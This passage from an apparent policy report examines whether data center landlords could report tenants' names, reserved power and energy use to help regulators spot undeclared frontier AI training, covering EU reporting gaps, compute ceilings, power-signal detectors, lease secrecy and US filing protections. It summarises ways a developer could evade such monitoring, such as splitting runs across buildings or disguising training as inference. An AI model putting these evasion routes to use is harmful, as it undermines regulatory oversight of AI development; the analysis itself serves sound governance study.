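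One colocation operator told Uptime Institute that several large cloud companies and corporate clients had also refused new contract clauses requiring them to supply data and help with compliance. Dietrich attributes this partly to a "mistaken belief" that compliance is the landlord's job alone. In practice an operator can't comply without its tenants' help, but the tenants seem to have read the regulation correctly, since it requires the operator to report and places no duty on colocation customers.

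Even when an operator insisted, the results were not necessarily useful. Equinix, a large colocation company, ordered its tenants to supply the capacity figures but got the definitions wrong, asking for the servers' performance per watt instead of their performance. A tenant with one server and a tenant with a thousand identical ones would have given the same answer, so the figures could not be added up. Dietrich also quotes another operator that considered sending all its tenants a general letter and hoping that no one would reply.

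Dietrich did not name the cloud companies, and most of this evidence comes from operators, who have an interest in blaming their customers. It is still specific enough to take seriously, and it fits the incentives, since an operator that pressed a tenant hard would have risked losing a major customer over a form that, in most countries, it faced no penalty for leaving incomplete.

### How much of the failure came from colocation

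Much of the data is missing because countries were slow to implement the reporting rules, rather than because of who owns the servers. At the end of January 2025, more than four months after the first deadline, only six of the 27 EU countries had passed the national legislation required for reporting, and only the German and Dutch laws carried penalties. Three countries had not appointed the official who gives operators access to the database, so operators there could not have filed.

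The form and the website also caused trouble. At a workshop in March 2025, 75% of the 71 people who answered a poll described reporting as difficult or fairly difficult. Many companies that run data centers for their own use, and so don't need data from tenants, seem not to have understood that they had to report.

By a rough calculation, if every country had matched Germany's 73%, the database would have held about 1,600 reports instead of 770, eliminating around 60% of the shortfall. Germany has plenty of colocation sites, so its lead probably reflects its earlier law, national register and penalties. The estimate somewhat overstates Germany's lead because its lower threshold brought in smaller sites.

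The figures by type of data center are too weak to settle the question. The European Commission's assessment compares the types only in a German table, which the consultants labeled a sample. The table shows that 60% of enterprise sites had reported, compared with 49% of colocation sites and 21% of co-hosting sites. Co-hosting operators own the servers and should have found reporting easier than colocation operators, so lack of access can't be the main reason for these differences. But the table covers only 230 of Germany's 335 reports, and the missing 105 could change the order.

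The remaining gaps specific to colocation are the missing server, storage and traffic data and the missing reports on buildings whose sole tenant told the landlord not to file. Better software and clearer instructions would not close either gap, because the company with the information had no legal duty to provide it. The number of buildings whose tenants did this is unknown, but even a few could hold a large share of the computing power.

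### The proposed remedies and the September 2026 rules

Uptime Institute proposes requiring the companies that run the IT equipment to report its capacity directly to the national or European database. Each company would file under an anonymous identifier and break down its figures by building, and data centers would also have identifiers. Dietrich suggests setting the reporting threshold somewhere between 100 and 250 kilowatts of installed equipment. At 1.4 kilowatts per accelerator, that is roughly 70 to 180 H100s, far fewer than frontier training requires.

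This would fix the main defect, since a tenant could no longer use its landlord to avoid reporting. It would also let the tenant withhold its inventory from a landlord that may be a competitor. For the idea to be suitable for overseeing AI, the regulator would need to know which company each identifier belongs to, and the landlord would still have to list its large tenants so that someone would notice if one failed to file. Even then, only the company that runs the servers would file, so at Abilene the report would come from Oracle and not OpenAI.

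The Commission's consultants, by contrast, recommended different requirements for different types of data center, and fewer items that are not directly related to energy efficiency. Participants in their survey and workshop suggested considering whether to remove customer-related items in certain cases, because operators may not have access to that information. This is reasonable for an energy regulator, which can calculate how efficiently a building is cooled without knowing what is in the racks. But a regulator interested in AI could lose the only part of the report that describes the computers.

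The next stage of the scheme relies mainly on what operators can measure. On September 21, 2026, the Commission published rules for an electronic label that will rate each data center. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the label will grade power usage effectiveness and water use per unit of IT energy from A to G. Power usage effectiveness is the site's total energy divided by its IT energy, and an A requires 1.15 or less. The label will also show the sources of the site's electricity and whether the site is ready to supply waste heat.

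None of this depends on a tenant's inventory. In *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), Uptime Institute complained that the March draft "does not address IT infrastructure efficiency". The main change in the final version was the addition of indicators for nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026). The rules also amend the 2024 regulation, but it is unclear whether they change what colocation operators must report about servers.

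The database will generate the first labels by August 15, 2027, if the rules pass a two-month review by the European Parliament and the Council. That review was due to end in late November 2026. InfoCom reports that each site's other figures, including its total electricity use, will stay confidential. The Commission plans to review the scheme by the end of 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026).

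The Commission may need tenants' data sooner, for its minimum performance standards for data centers. It is consulting on the standards until December 14, 2026, and expects to adopt them in the second quarter of 2027. In 2025 Dietrich expected such standards to cover how heavily servers are used and how much computing a site delivers per megawatt-hour. If the Commission includes either measure, it will need data from inside tenants' racks, and colocation operators will again have to ask tenants for it. The National Law Review already advises operators to review their "customer data arrangements".

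### What the scheme never asked for

The European form requires the names of a site's owner and operator but not its tenants. Operators also don't report how many customers they have, or how much power each customer has reserved or uses. An operator that meters every tenant's circuits reports only the total for the building.

The scheme therefore did not test whether operators could report tenants' names and contracted power, which are the easiest part of a report on AI tenants because operators can read them from their leases. Its poor results for data held by tenants are a good reason not to ask operators for accelerator counts.

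Adding those two items to the European form would affect few operators. Only 55 of the data centers in the first round reported more than 10 megawatts of installed IT power, and a smaller building would rarely have a 10-megawatt tenant. National governments and the Commission can already see the individual reports, so they would not need a new database. It would be harder to collect reports on the buildings that the large cloud companies told their landlords to leave out. Those buildings matter because a single tenant that fills a whole building is likely to be large.

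## What the reports would reveal about frontier training

If a regulator received every major tenant's name, reserved power and monthly electricity use, it would start with the electricity use to look for undeclared frontier training, because every operation on a chip uses energy. The regulator could use the monthly figure to calculate the most computing a tenant could have done, but not to determine what the computing was for.

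### A ceiling on training compute

To find the ceiling, the regulator multiplies the energy used by the tenant's servers by the number of operations their chips can perform per joule at peak speed. (A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second.)

A tenant whose servers draw 50 megawatts for 90 days uses 108 gigawatt-hours, or about 3.9 × 10^14 joules. A GB200 GPU performs 2.5 × 10^15 dense 16-bit operations a second and accounts for about 1.8 kilowatts of IT load, or 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. A tenant using these GPUs could therefore perform at most about 5.4 × 10^26 operations in that time. Epoch AI's estimates for Abilene, which uses the same GPUs, imply 1.2 × 10^12 operations per joule and a maximum of 4.8 × 10^26.

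The ceiling depends on the chip, which a colocation operator may not know. The same electricity would allow at most 2.7 × 10^26 operations with H100s and 7.5 × 10^26 with Google's Ironwood. The number format matters too, because California's law counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally. A cautious regulator would assume Ironwood and 8-bit arithmetic, which raises the ceiling to about 1.5 × 10^27.

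Real training falls well short of peak speed. If the 50-megawatt tenant runs GB200s near full power and achieves the 14% to 35% of peak that Nvidia measured in its own training jobs, it performs between 0.8 and 1.9 × 10^26 operations, so the regulator could not tell whether the tenant had passed the 10^26 threshold.

Multiplying the ceiling by the share of peak gives too low an estimate if the servers draw less than full power. If the chips complete 30% of their peak operations while drawing 65% of full power, for example, the correct multiplier is 30 divided by 65, or 46%, which raises the estimate from 1.6 × 10^26 to 2.5 × 10^26.

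Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, to test the method. Training took about 30.8 million GPU-hours on H100s, or 43 gigawatt-hours at 1.4 kilowatts per GPU. That much energy could support at most 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25. A regulator with only the electricity figure could reasonably have suspected a run above 10^26 operations, when the actual total was little more than a third of that.

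The public has only outside estimates for larger models. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 2 × 10^25 operations for OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025. In 90 days, the 50-megawatt tenant could have trained several models on the scale of GPT-4. To match Grok 4, it would have had to run at almost its peak speed throughout, which no developer manages.

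A regulator could use the ceiling to clear some tenants. Even with Ironwood and 8-bit arithmetic, 10^26 operations take at least 7 gigawatt-hours, so a tenant that used 3 gigawatt-hours in a year could not have performed that many. But a 10-megawatt tenant uses 7 gigawatt-hours in a month, so the test would clear few of the AI companies that the duty covers. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 operations takes only three days at that power.

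The ceiling is more useful for checking a specific declaration. For the 50-megawatt tenant, it would rule out a claim that the GB200s performed 8 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic during those 90 days.

### What else the same electricity could have done

A tenant that serves a model to users can draw as much power as one that trains a model, but in principle the two loads have different daily patterns. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) describes training as a steady industrial load that keeps thousands of accelerators near their rated power for days or months, while demand for inference rises and falls with users' activity over the day and week. Hourly readings could therefore distinguish a hall that only trains models from one that only serves users.

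Many halls both train and serve models, however, and a large mixed fleet such as Alibaba's has a nearly flat load. So does a company that serves customers on several continents or fills quiet hours with low-priority jobs. A regulator therefore could not treat steady power use as evidence of training.

Reinforcement learning mixes training and inference within one project. The developer has a model produce many answers, scores them and adjusts the model to favor the better ones. The chips run inference to produce the answers, and this can use a large part of the computation. The recitals of the EU's AI Act nevertheless count all computation meant to improve a model before its release, including the generation of synthetic training data. A developer could therefore add a great deal to its total under the Act while its electricity use resembled that of a chatbot service.

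Fine-tuning an existing model causes the opposite problem, because it can matter a lot while using very little electricity. Suppose a tenant downloads a capable open model and uses 10^23 operations to adapt it to a new purpose. At a quarter of peak speed on GB200s, that takes about 80 megawatt-hours. A 10-megawatt tenant uses that much in eight hours, so no monthly figure would reveal the fine-tuning.

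A tenant could also hide extra work behind work it had declared. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much undeclared computation would fit within the electricity that the declared work might plausibly need. The margin is wide because the energy used per operation varies so much. On an Nvidia A100 it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, mainly because of the number format. Even within 16-bit arithmetic it varied twofold, mostly with the values being multiplied.

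In the worst case, the electricity record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in its declared format. The figure can exceed one because the hidden work might use a faster format. Under the strictest conditions Kimpson and colleagues considered, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, that figure fell to 5.9%. If GB200s behaved like the A100, 5.9% of the 50-megawatt tenant's capacity would still be about 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the European threshold.

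Their calculation assumes a perfect meter and data for the exact period in question, which an annual total would not provide.

### What cloud providers know and landlords don't

A cloud provider owns the servers, so it can learn much more than a landlord can about the work running on them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers carry out two checks. Workload classification identifies what kind of job a customer is running, such as large-scale training or inference. Compute accounting estimates how many operations the customer used.

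The simpler form of accounting needs only billing data. The provider multiplies the peak speed of the rented chips by the rental time and an assumed share of peak. This is the same calculation as the energy ceiling, but it starts from the chips, so nobody has to guess their type. The more precise form uses measurements, such as readings from the chips' own counters or the traffic to their memory. Either way, the result is an upper limit for any single job, because the customer may have run several.

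Heim and colleagues give an example in which 10^26 operations require about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% of peak. The chip count looks too high, because at the H100's published 16-bit speed about 38,000 would be enough, drawing around 53 megawatts. A regulator that adopted the larger number as its threshold would miss customers capable of the run.

Classification could also begin with billing data, since a customer that rents tens of thousands of connected accelerators for months probably intends to train a model. The provider could then look for other signs of frontier training: steady chip use, regular communication between servers and little external traffic. In interviews, six commercial providers of different sizes indicated that they often already collect such data to improve their services.

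Earlier classifiers were 95% accurate at telling apart AI jobs with ten different model designs. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high for reports to a regulator. They recommend asking customers to declare large jobs, checking the declarations automatically and investigating the doubtful cases. The same approach is sensible for landlords' reports, which would contain far fewer of the signals.

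| Signal | Cloud provider | Colocation operator |
|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | No, only contracted power, lease dates and perhaps an old equipment list |
| Power | For each server | For each tenant's circuits |
| Traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | No, because the tenant owns the network in its hall |
| Traffic in and out of the site | Yes, often for billing | Only if it sells the tenant its connection |
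| Chip activity and memory traffic | Some providers | No |
| Code, training data and model settings | No | No |

A colocation operator can measure only power use and, in some buildings, the volume of outside traffic. Heim and colleagues list power among the useful measurements but note that it does not rise in proportion to computation. The operator could not do either check on its own. At Abilene, Oracle could do both, while Crusoe could only report how much electricity Oracle's halls used.

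### Recognizing training from power readings

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether fast power readings could fill some of this gap. Most of their results come from sensors on or next to the chips, where a landlord has no access.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tested a classifier that uses nine measurements Nvidia's chips report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, the classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised jobs. About 3% of non-training runs triggered a false alarm. At that rate, an honest inference company facing one independent check a month would have a 31% chance of at least one false accusation in a year.

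The readings also pass through software that the chips' owner controls. A cloud provider could therefore trust them when checking a customer, but a regulator could not trust them when checking the owner unless the chips were protected against tampering.

An external sensor avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training stood out mainly because of the step in which the chip updates the model's weights, which does not happen during inference.

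They also tried four ways to disguise training as inference, testing the detector on each one after also training it on examples of the other three. It caught at least 99% of training under three of the disguises and between 48% and 88% under the fourth. An additional rule raised the rate for the fourth to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. These results come from a single GPU, so it is unclear how well they would apply to a cluster of different chips.

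A regulator could record a tenant's declared work and flag everything else, rather than use a detector that recognizes training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this method on 23.4 hours of readings from an H200 GPU. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, usually within about three seconds.

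The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, monitors on 10,000 GPUs would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate reliably. The reference recordings are the other weakness. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of them, the alarm was on almost constantly during that work, which an inspector would notice. When the recordings contained training, the monitor could miss later training without any warning. An inspector would therefore need to control what the chips did during the recording.

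All three experiments need access to the tenant's chips or the cables inside its servers. A fourth uses a power meter that a landlord could install. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) looks for a regular fluctuation in a site's total power, about once a second, caused by the synchronized pauses of training. The frequency drifts as hardware heats up or degrades, so the paper adapts a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow the changing signal.

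In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A regulator watching all day would collect 288 such recordings and get about three false alarms from an honest site. When the recordings from a simulated day were combined into a single test, only 3 of 2,000 honest sites triggered it.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the method found only a third of the runs. Hourly or 30-second readings are far too slow. Two readings a second for 90 days come to about 15.6 million numbers, which is easy to store. The landlord usually owns the panels that feed a tenant's racks, so it could add faster meters there without touching the servers.

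Kimpson and colleagues also simulated eight ways to hide the beat. Only one seriously threatened the method, and its strongest version escaped detection in 13% of runs after a full day. In small-scale training tests, that version nearly doubled the computation needed to reach the same result. It is unclear whether the increase would be as large for a frontier model.

The method has bigger problems than disguise. Servers that only process users' prompts, or a batch of automated model tests, can produce the kind of regular cycle it detects. It would also pick up permitted training and fine-tuning, and it can't measure the size of a run. The landlord's energy figures would give only an upper limit on the size. Batteries between the chips and the meter could erase the cycle.

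All the power data in this study are also synthetic. The training model uses published measurements, but the researchers built the inference model themselves and have not checked it against a real site. A regulator should want a trial at a working data center before requiring landlords to buy new meters.

Network traffic is a less developed alternative. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a digital fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a data center. If challenged, the company that ran the work would have to show that its declared work matched the recorded traffic. The design is still schematic, and it would need that company's cooperation. In a colocation building, that company is the tenant or its customer.

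### Runs split across buildings

A developer can split a training run between buildings that lack fast links by training in one for a month, saving the model and continuing in another. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this, such as a lease ending or a newer cluster opening elsewhere.

Suppose the 50-megawatt run spends 30 days in each of three buildings in turn. At a quarter of peak speed, each landlord's electricity figures would correspond to about 4.5 × 10^25 operations. None would reach 10^26, but the total would be about 1.35 × 10^26. If all three landlords reported monthly energy under the same tenant name, the regulator could add the figures and would also see the 50-megawatt load move from one building to the next. With annual reports, the regulator could still add the figures but would not see the load move.

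To stay below a 10-megawatt reporting threshold, a developer would have to divide the same run among at least six tenancies. That is inconvenient but possible for a well-funded company, particularly if it rents through different cloud providers. The landlords' reports would then contain nothing about the run, unless the cloud providers were themselves large tenants.

A patient developer might not need to split anything. A single 10-megawatt tenancy running GB200s near full power for a year could perform at most 4.4 × 10^26 operations, or about 1.1 × 10^26 at a quarter of peak speed. A developer could therefore stay just below the threshold and pass 10^26 in about a year without appearing in any report. Few companies would wait that long, because competitors with larger clusters would release better models in the meantime.

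*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a country trying to hide training from inspectors. It rates the number of accelerators in a job as a poor signal, because a government that controls all the data centers can split a large job into pieces that look harmless. A domestic regulator has an easier task, since unrelated landlords have no reason to coordinate their reports to help a tenant hide a job.

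Heim and colleagues suggest that providers record the rate at which customers use computing power as well as the total. A customer that rented enough hardware for a frontier run would then stand out even if it left before finishing it. Similarly, a landlord could report a tenant's reserved power from the first day of the lease, before the tenant had used any energy.

Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument that regulators could detect split runs if each cloud provider could reliably recognize training on its own chips. Landlords can't meet that condition. Their reports could help find the pieces of a run, but only the companies that own or use the servers could confirm that the pieces belong together.

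### What outsiders already know

Researchers outside government already estimate the capacity of many large AI sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database built from satellite images, permits and other open sources. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the staff research each site and then use models to estimate its IT power, computing capacity and cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells similar information to companies. It adds that Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to analyze the images, which makes its estimates harder for others to check.

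Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, last updated on September 3, 2026, estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of IT power and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. The estimate is based on cooling equipment visible from above, regulatory filings and the availability of different chips. At peak speed, that hardware could perform 10^26 operations in about six days. The public can therefore already tell, without any report from the operator, that a frontier run could take place in Omaha.

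The entry is less definite about who uses the chips. It lists Google as their owner but marks Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as a "speculative" user, and it doesn't estimate how busy the chips are. A legal duty to report tenants' names and monthly energy use would add the most information at sites like this one, though the name reported for Omaha would probably be Google's, which is already known.

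Reports would add more information when tenants share a building. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings as one AI data center if they have the same hardware owner or facility operator, so one entry can include several tenants. The operator knows how those tenants divide the power. Outside researchers also concentrate on the largest sites and may be unable to recognize a 15-megawatt AI tenant in an ordinary colocation building.

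A regulator could also use Epoch AI's projections for Omaha to keep its conversion factors up to date. The projections imply that by the third quarter of 2028 each kilowatt there will support about 2.7 times as much computing as it does now.

Outside estimates could help a regulator check operators' reports. If an operator reported 10 megawatts of reserved power in a building whose cooling equipment suggested 60, an inspector would have a reason to visit. Because these estimates cover whole buildings, they can't reveal that an operator had swapped two tenants' figures. Outsiders can also study sites in countries that would never share their reports. In November 2026, for example, Epoch AI published an analysis of a Huawei data center in Horinger, China.

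### Which questions the reports could answer

The three items answer different questions, and some questions need information that no landlord has.

| Question | What the regulator needs | How far the answer goes |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should it ask about a site? | Tenant's name | To the tenant, who may be renting the chips to someone else |
| Could a run above 10^26 operations fit there? | Reserved power | A maximum that depends on the assumed chip and number format |
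| Did the tenant use enough electricity for such a run, and when? | Monthly energy | Can clear small users and give rough dates |
| Did one company use enough across several sites? | Names and monthly energy from every operator | Works only if the company rents under names that the regulator can connect |
| Is a developer's declared total possible? | All three items, plus the chip type | Can expose a total that is too high for the site, but not one that is too low |
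| Was the work training or inference? | Fast power readings or data from the server owner | Promising in experiments, but untested at a working site |
| How many operations did the run use? | The tenant's or developer's own records | The landlord's energy figure only sets an upper limit |

Reports from landlords alone could at most give a regulator a list of tenants that had enough electricity for a frontier training run but had declared no run that would explain it. The regulator would then need the legal power to make each tenant disclose what it had been running.

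## Lease secrecy, trade secrets and protected filing

Facility operators usually promise their tenants secrecy, so telling a regulator about a tenant could breach the lease. These promises commonly exempt disclosures that the law requires. How much an operator can reveal therefore depends on whether the regulator orders it to report or merely asks.

### What the leases keep secret

Companies that sell shares to the American public must file their most important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which publishes them. The companies may black out some terms first, so the public copies of data center leases vary widely in what they reveal.

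Rhodium Renewables, a bitcoin miner, leased three powered shells in Texas under an *Amended and Restated Datacenter Lease* (2022) whose confidentiality clause can still be read. The landlord and tenant agreed to keep the lease terms secret, including the power reserved for the tenant. Each side's customers and billing records are also confidential, even if they are not marked that way. Neither company may name the other in a press release without the other's consent.

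Either company may tell its lenders, lawyers and investors if they also promise secrecy. It may also disclose whatever securities law, any other law or a court ruling requires, but no more. Before a disclosure required by law or a court, it must promptly notify the other company in writing, though the clause sets no number of days. It must then cooperate with that company's lawful efforts to "resist, limit or delay disclosure" or to obtain confidential treatment.

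Applied Digital's *Form 8-K/A* (2025) contains a lease to CoreWeave for a building on the developer's campus in Ellendale, North Dakota. The text under the heading "Confidentiality" is redacted, so outsiders can't tell whether the lease has an exception for disclosures required by law. Applied Digital also redacted the rule on when the landlord may enter the tenant's space. The SEC allows such redactions if the terms are not material to investors and the company treats them as private. Applied Digital's *Datacenter Lease* (2025), for an earlier CoreWeave building, carries the same redaction notice. Both documents name CoreWeave on the cover.

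Two other landlords, TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, filed agreements with longer confidentiality clauses. Both are bitcoin miners that have moved into hosting AI hardware, and both have leased space to Fluidstack, an AI cloud company. Google guarantees part of Fluidstack's rent in each case and may take over the lease if Fluidstack defaults. A three-way agreement sets out these rights, and the parties must keep even its "existence" secret unless a law, regulation, court ruling, subpoena or civil investigative demand requires disclosure. The disclosing company must notify the others beforehand where the law allows and, if they ask, help them seek confidential treatment at their expense.

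The two landlords blacked out different details. Under both agreements, Google must offer a transition period to any large customer of Fluidstack that still has equipment in the building when Google takes over. TeraWulf's copy defines a large customer as one that needs at least 200 megawatts. Cipher Mining blacked out its threshold in the *Recognition Agreement* (2025), along with the entire attached lease.

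### Orders and requests

A law requiring operators to report their tenants would fit the exceptions in all three legible clauses. The exceptions also cover laws passed after the parties signed, so operators would not have to renegotiate old leases.

A regulator's request for voluntary disclosure would not fit the exception for disclosures required by law. The closest alternative in the TeraWulf and Cipher agreements allows disclosure for "valid business and accounting purposes", but it requires seven business days' notice, and the recipient must have a need to know and a duty of secrecy. An operator could argue that staying on good terms with its regulator is a business purpose, but few lawyers would advise relying on that. The operator could also ask the tenant for consent, though a tenant with something to hide would refuse. Voluntary answers would be risky for the same reason under the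 confidentiality agreements that bind most Malaysian operators.

The limit on how much an operator may disclose affects how a reporting duty should be worded. An operator that has to report a tenant's name and monthly energy use is not allowed to add hourly readings or mention that it suspects another company is using the chips. A regulator that wants to know about end users therefore has to ask about them on the form. Crusoe could then name OpenAI at Abilene without breaching a clause like Rhodium's, because the law would require the answer.

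Notice to the tenant is harmless for a routine report, and one letter at the start of the lease could probably cover every later filing. In an investigation, however, notice is a problem because it would warn a company suspected of re-exporting chips. The law could forbid operators to tell the tenant in such cases, as American law forbids banks to tell customers about reports of suspicious transactions. The TeraWulf and Cipher clauses already allow for such a ban, since they require notice only where it is lawful. Rhodium's clause lacks that exception, but a court would be unlikely to punish a landlord for obeying the ban.

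A tenant could also delay the first reports by using its right to resist disclosure. A regulator can limit this by requiring the operator to file on time while the tenant argues separately about whether anyone else may see the data.

### Foreign law and information the operator can't demand

A contract's governing law determines how a court interprets the contract, but does not exempt the landlord from other laws. For example, New York law governs the agreement for Cipher's site in Texas, but a Texas reporting law would still bind the landlord. CoreWeave's lease with Applied Digital avoids this mismatch by adopting the law of the state where the building is.

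The same reasoning mostly applies across borders. If a lease in Johor is governed by English law and Malaysia orders the landlord to report its tenants, an exception with wording such as "required by law" would normally cover the Malaysian order. Even without an exception, English courts generally won't enforce a promise that is illegal to perform in the country where performance takes place.

Requests for information are harder to answer when they come from outside the country where the data center is located. A chip supplier following the new US export rule may ask a Malaysian landlord how it checks who owns its customers. The landlord may have only a commercial reason to answer, and its leases may not permit disclosure on that basis. Some governments also restrict what can be disclosed to foreign authorities. China's Data Security Law forbids organizations in China from giving data stored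 there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval.

An exception for legal duties lets an operator pass on what it knows but does not entitle it to learn more. Rhodium's lease treats all data on the tenant's equipment as the tenant's confidential information, and the landlord may use its key to enter the shells only in an emergency, so it can't walk in and count machines. The large cloud companies that refused to supply data to European landlords also relied on the landlords' lack of a contractual right to it. A landlord could ask for a reporting clause in each new lease, but a tenant that takes a whole building can usually get it removed.

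An operator's own meter readings are easier to report. Rhodium's lease uses them to determine when the tenant's equipment can draw an agreed amount of power. Google's right to withdraw from the Cipher lease during its first six years also depends on whether the installed equipment can draw less than half of an agreed capacity. Landlords and tenants are evidently willing to exchange such figures when rent or a guarantee depends on them.

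### Who a leak could hurt

AI developers would worry most about their competitors. If a rival obtained the monthly energy figures of a developer that had kept 300 megawatts of GB200s near full power for 90 days, it could estimate the size of the training run. At the 14% to 35% of peak speed that Nvidia measured in its own training jobs, the run would have taken between about 5 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 operations. That range is wide, but the rival could still judge whether the next model was likely to be much larger than the last. A sudden drop in power would suggest that the main training run had finished and that a release might follow within months, though the developer might instead have moved the work elsewhere.

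Low utilization figures could hurt as well. A cloud company whose chips sat mostly idle would not want its investors or customers to know, since customers could use the information to negotiate lower prices. An official who saw the figures before they were public could trade on them.

Landlords and chip sellers could use the reports in negotiations. A landlord already knows how much power its own tenants use, so it would gain mainly from other landlords' filings. If it learned that a developer had filled all its space elsewhere and that a lease was about to end, it could ask for more rent. A chip seller could judge how urgently a customer needed hardware. Tenants could also benefit from knowing which landlords had empty halls.

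Epoch AI publishes satellite-based estimates for many large AI campuses, so spies and saboteurs would learn little from a campus's location. A list of which company's work runs in which hall would be more useful to someone trying to steal a model or interrupt its training. A national register would hold the whole list, so a single theft could expose every large tenant. These risks are the best reason to be cautious about tenants' names, particularly in shared buildings where outsiders can't match a company to a hall.

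### What companies already announce

Landlords often publicize the information that their leases protect, because large contracts attract investors and lenders. The day after Cipher signed its redacted agreement, Fluidstack's law firm, Cooley, disclosed the tenant, the site, the capacity of more than 160 megawatts and Google's guarantee of $1.4 billion of the rent in *Fluidstack Announces $3 Billion in Contracted Revenue for 10-Year HPC Data Center* (2025). Cooley's *Fluidstack Announces Three Data Center Lease Agreements, Including Data Campus Expansion* (2025) had already given the same details for TeraWulf's site in western New York, including a capacity of more than 360 megawatts and a $3.2 billion guarantee.

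Some landlords also report their progress. Galaxy (2025), a financial company that owns the Helios campus in Texas, announced that CoreWeave had committed to 393 megawatts there. By July 2026 the commitment had grown to 526 megawatts and Galaxy had delivered the first 133, according to The Block's *Galaxy delivers 133 MW of critical IT load to CoreWeave* (2026). A report on reserved capacity would have given a regulator much the same information.

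Even the price of space is easy to estimate. Fierce Network's *CoreWeave leases 250 MW from Applied Digital's AI factory in North Dakota* reports that Applied Digital expected about $7 billion in revenue over 15 years, or about $1.9 million per megawatt per year. CoStar's *North Dakota data center deal stands out* called publishing that revenue "a rare disclosure for a commercial deal". The Cipher and TeraWulf leases also come to about $1.9 million per megawatt per year. Someone who knows the going rate can estimate a lease's capacity from its value, so redacting the capacity achieves little if the landlord announces the revenue.

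Some tenants do not agree to be named. Bloomberg's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026) reports that Hut 8, another bitcoin miner turned AI landlord, announced a lease in Nueces County, Texas, worth at least $9.8 billion over 15 years, but declined to name the "high-investment-grade" tenant. At $1.9 million per megawatt per year, the lease would be for roughly 350 megawatts, though rates vary. A lease at the Rockdale, Texas, campus of Riot, also a bitcoin miner, will bring in about $9.1 billion for 191 megawatts through June 2048, according to Foley, Riot's law firm. That is closer to $2.4 million per megawatt per year.

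These announcements come mostly from listed landlords that want to show investors their contracts. Private companies such as Crusoe have less reason to publish, and a tenant that uses a shell company will try to avoid any announcement. Landlords advertise how much capacity they have sold but not how much of it a tenant uses.

| Item | How often it is already public | Main harm from a leak | Sensitivity |
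|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant's name | Often, for large leases with listed landlords | Helps thieves find a developer's work, or reveals an unannounced deal | Low once announced, high before |
| Reserved capacity | Often, in round numbers | Reveals expansion plans and weakens the tenant's bargaining position | Moderate, but high for future capacity |
| Utilization | Rarely | Reveals the timing of training runs and weak demand | High for recent monthly figures, low after a year or two |

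Utilization needs the most protection, but many leases protect it least clearly. Rhodium's lease defines confidential information as what one party has disclosed or made available to the other. A landlord could argue that readings from its own meters are not confidential, because the tenant never disclosed them. The tenant could answer that its billing records are confidential by default. A reporting law should explicitly protect each tenant's energy figures, whoever collected them.

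### American rules for protecting a filing

The 2024 proposal on computing clusters relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information from industry for national defense. Section 705(d) bars the government from publishing or disclosing information that the president deems confidential or that the company has asked to keep confidential, unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defense. An official who willfully breaks the rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

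A company therefore gets protection by asking for it. The main weakness of section 705(d) is that it covers only information collected under section 705. If Congress created a reporting duty for data center operators in another law, it would have to write a similar clause or rely on the general rules.

The general rules come from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records. Exemption 4 lets the agency withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from a person or company. For decades, federal courts usually asked whether release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019).

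*Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, had asked the Agriculture Department how much each store received in food stamp payments. The court ruled that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. It left open whether information given without such an assurance also qualifies. The case resembles landlords reporting on their tenants, because the government had obtained the figures from payment processors, not directly from the stores, yet the stores' information was still protected.

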